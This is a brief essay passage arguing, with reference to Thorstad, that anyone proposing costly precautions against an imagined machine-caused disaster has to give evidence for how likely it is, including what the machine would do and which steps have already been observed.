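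This way of deciding goes wrong when people make up the probabilities. If a loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it seems to justify almost any expense, and anyone can imagine a disaster that likely. Thorstad's demand for evidence matters most here. Someone who wants a costly precaution has to explain why the chance of disaster is nearer to one in a hundred than to one in a billion, though they don't have to prove that the disaster will happen. The explanation has to cover what the machine would do, what resources it would need, and which of the steps people have already seen a machine carry out.
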